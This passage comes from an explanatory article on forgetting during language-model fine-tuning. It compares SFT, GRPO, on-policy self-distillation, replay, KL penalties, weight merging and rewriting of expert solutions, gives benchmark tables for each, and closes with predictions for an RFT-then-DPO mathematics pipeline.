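The numbers in brackets above only partly support the KL explanation. GRPO has a much lower KL than both kinds of SFT, as expected, but between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot *less* in four of the six rows. Across all models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation. They estimated KL from only 100 examples and pooled tasks with very different KL scales, so the true relationship could be stronger.

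Other results are mixed on whether models that move further from the original forget more. In mathematics training with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT moved the model furthest and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept it close to the original. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate link between distance and forgetting on one dataset. On another dataset, of biomedical questions, models that moved further often forgot less. Each of these correlations rests on only six models.

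Part of the difficulty is that researchers can measure the distance on either the old task or the new one. *TMS* (2026) proves that the change in a model's score on an old task cannot exceed the average of √(2 KL), with KL measured on questions *from that old task*. A KL of 0.02 would allow a change of up to 20 points. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task instead, because nobody can list everything a model could already do. The proof does not rule out a model changing a lot on mathematics questions and hardly at all in conversation, or the reverse. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why movement on the new task should disrupt old abilities.

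### Written by the model, but still off-policy

After seeing an error message or a correct solution, a model can write an answer that it would almost never have written unaided, because its next attempt will contain steps it would otherwise have missed. The model generated this text itself, but the text is off-policy for the same model without the hint.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, compared two ways to use such hints in training Qwen3-8B to program:

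- In their on-policy method, SDPO, the model writes an attempt without help. A copy that can see the feedback then rereads the attempt and gives its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the model towards them.
- In the SFT version, the copy that sees the feedback writes a new answer, and the model learns to imitate the successful ones.

| | Programming | Average on other tests | Creative writing |
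|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 43.5 | 13.7 |
| SFT on answers written with feedback | 42.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 | 10.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 |

SDPO learned more and forgot less than SFT, but the difference in forgetting is only one point. All three methods caused some forgetting, and SFT scored highest on following instructions (83.7, against 83.2 for SDPO). The order fits the theory, but the gaps are too small to be strong evidence for it.

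Later work is less favourable to on-policy self-distillation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues applied it to five models that reason at length, using solutions as the hint. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% of its original value. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that SDPO can speed up learning of a new subject but does not prevent forgetting, and can collapse on unfamiliar material.

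The mathematics in *Denser ≠ Better* suggests a reason. A teacher that has seen the solution may raise the share of correct answers and also change which correct answers the model prefers. This change in preference adds distance without improving accuracy, and it accounts for the whole difference of 2.03 between policies A and B in the race-track example.

### General data, fresh samples and penalties

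Mixing in general data, as ChatGLM-Math did, is the simplest remedy, but which model writes the answers also matters. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes training Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents. To protect its conversational skills, the developers added ordinary chat prompts with answers Qwen3-8B had written before the training. These answers preserved its skills better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. Although the larger model's answers may well be better, Qwen3-8B's own answers reinforce what it already does.

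*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with a model of only 2 million parameters, which learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another. When the model also trained on self-generated examples of the earlier tasks, it forgot nothing. In a separate language-modelling test, a KL penalty on this kind of replay data preserved old behaviour slightly better than plain next-token training.

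The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning applies to questions from the new task, and it may do little to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO and found about the same balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A penalty on old material targets forgetting more directly, but *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it requires sampling from the old model and running it alongside the new one, which is often impractical in large-scale training.

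Resampling between rounds has the best direct evidence for a method like RFT, from the experiment that used a new set of answers for each pass. Resampling takes more computation but needs no old data and no change to the loss.

### Merging weights

Developers can also let a model forget and then undo part of the change. They fine-tune it as usual, then move every weight part of the way back:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_old + λ θ_new

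If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.60 afterwards, λ = 0.3 gives 0.53.

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, found that this improved SFT on both new and old problems. They then developed a variant called grafting, which fine-tunes an earlier version of the model, such as the base model, and adds a scaled copy of the resulting weight change to the finished chat or reasoning model. The idea is that an earlier version has fewer specialised skills for the new training to disturb.

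The researchers also tested grafting on Qwen3-1.7B's own solutions to hard mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem up to 32 times, and they kept one correct solution per problem. Grafting did about as well as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on new problems of the same kind and scored about eight points higher on old tasks.

Wu and colleagues applied merging to the SFT model too, so the eight points are what learning the change on an earlier version added to plain merging. The "old tasks" were also mathematics (three sets of competition problems), so the result doesn't show how well the method preserves conversation or writing skills. Still, the method avoids repeated sampling, which took about 90% of the time in each step of on-policy self-distillation.

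### Rewriting outside solutions

Some problems are too hard for a model to solve even once, so it needs solutions from elsewhere. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, make such solutions more like the model's own before training on them. The model reads an expert solution and starts to write its own version. The method repeatedly cuts this version at a random point, has the model write a new ending with the expert solution in view, and accepts or rejects that ending by a rule that favours text the model would be likely to write without help. Karan and colleagues prove that, in the ideal form of the method, each step leaves the text at least as close to the model's own distribution as before.

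The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Old" is the average of five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Chemistry | Old | Medicine | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| SFT on a single rewrite | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
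| SFT after repeated rewriting | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

(The paper gives 59.7 for the untrained model's average, but its five scores average 60.3.)

Repeated rewriting helped most in chemistry. In medicine, having the model rewrite each solution once in its own words gave nearly all of the benefit with far less computation. Medical training on the original solutions cut the GSM8K score from 91.8 to 36.4, while repeated rewriting kept it at 83.3. Rewriting reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, since even with the best method, the model lost almost nine points on the old tests after medical training.

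### What this predicts for RFT followed by DPO

Xu and colleagues did not publish KL divergences for ChatGLM-Math, so the predictions here are inferences from other models.

The RFT stage should pose more of a risk to old abilities. Filtering a model's own answers gives it a training target close to what it already does, but sampling those answers only once makes this stage resemble Self-SFT. ChatGLM-Math also restarted from the base model, so its conversational ability after this stage should depend almost entirely on the general data in the mixture, regardless of the quality of the mathematics answers. A pipeline that continued from the chat model would start with that ability but could lose it. Sampling new answers for each pass or lowering the learning rate should help preserve it.

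The critic can also affect forgetting. The model can keep its usual mix of methods if the critic accepts any sound solution. If the critic consistently favours long, detailed solutions, fewer answers pass and the training target moves further from the model's usual answers, as with the filter that accepted only one race-track method. Harder questions have the same effect because fewer of the model's answers are right.

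The DPO stage should cause less forgetting because its pairs came from the model that RFT had just produced and its training was much lighter. The main danger is likelihood displacement, which can increase the distance without improving accuracy. The cross-entropy term limits this, but it also pulls the model towards the wording of one chosen answer.

The published language scores loosely fit these predictions. But general preference pairs could also explain the improvement after DPO, so we can't confirm from the scores that staying close to the starting model caused it.
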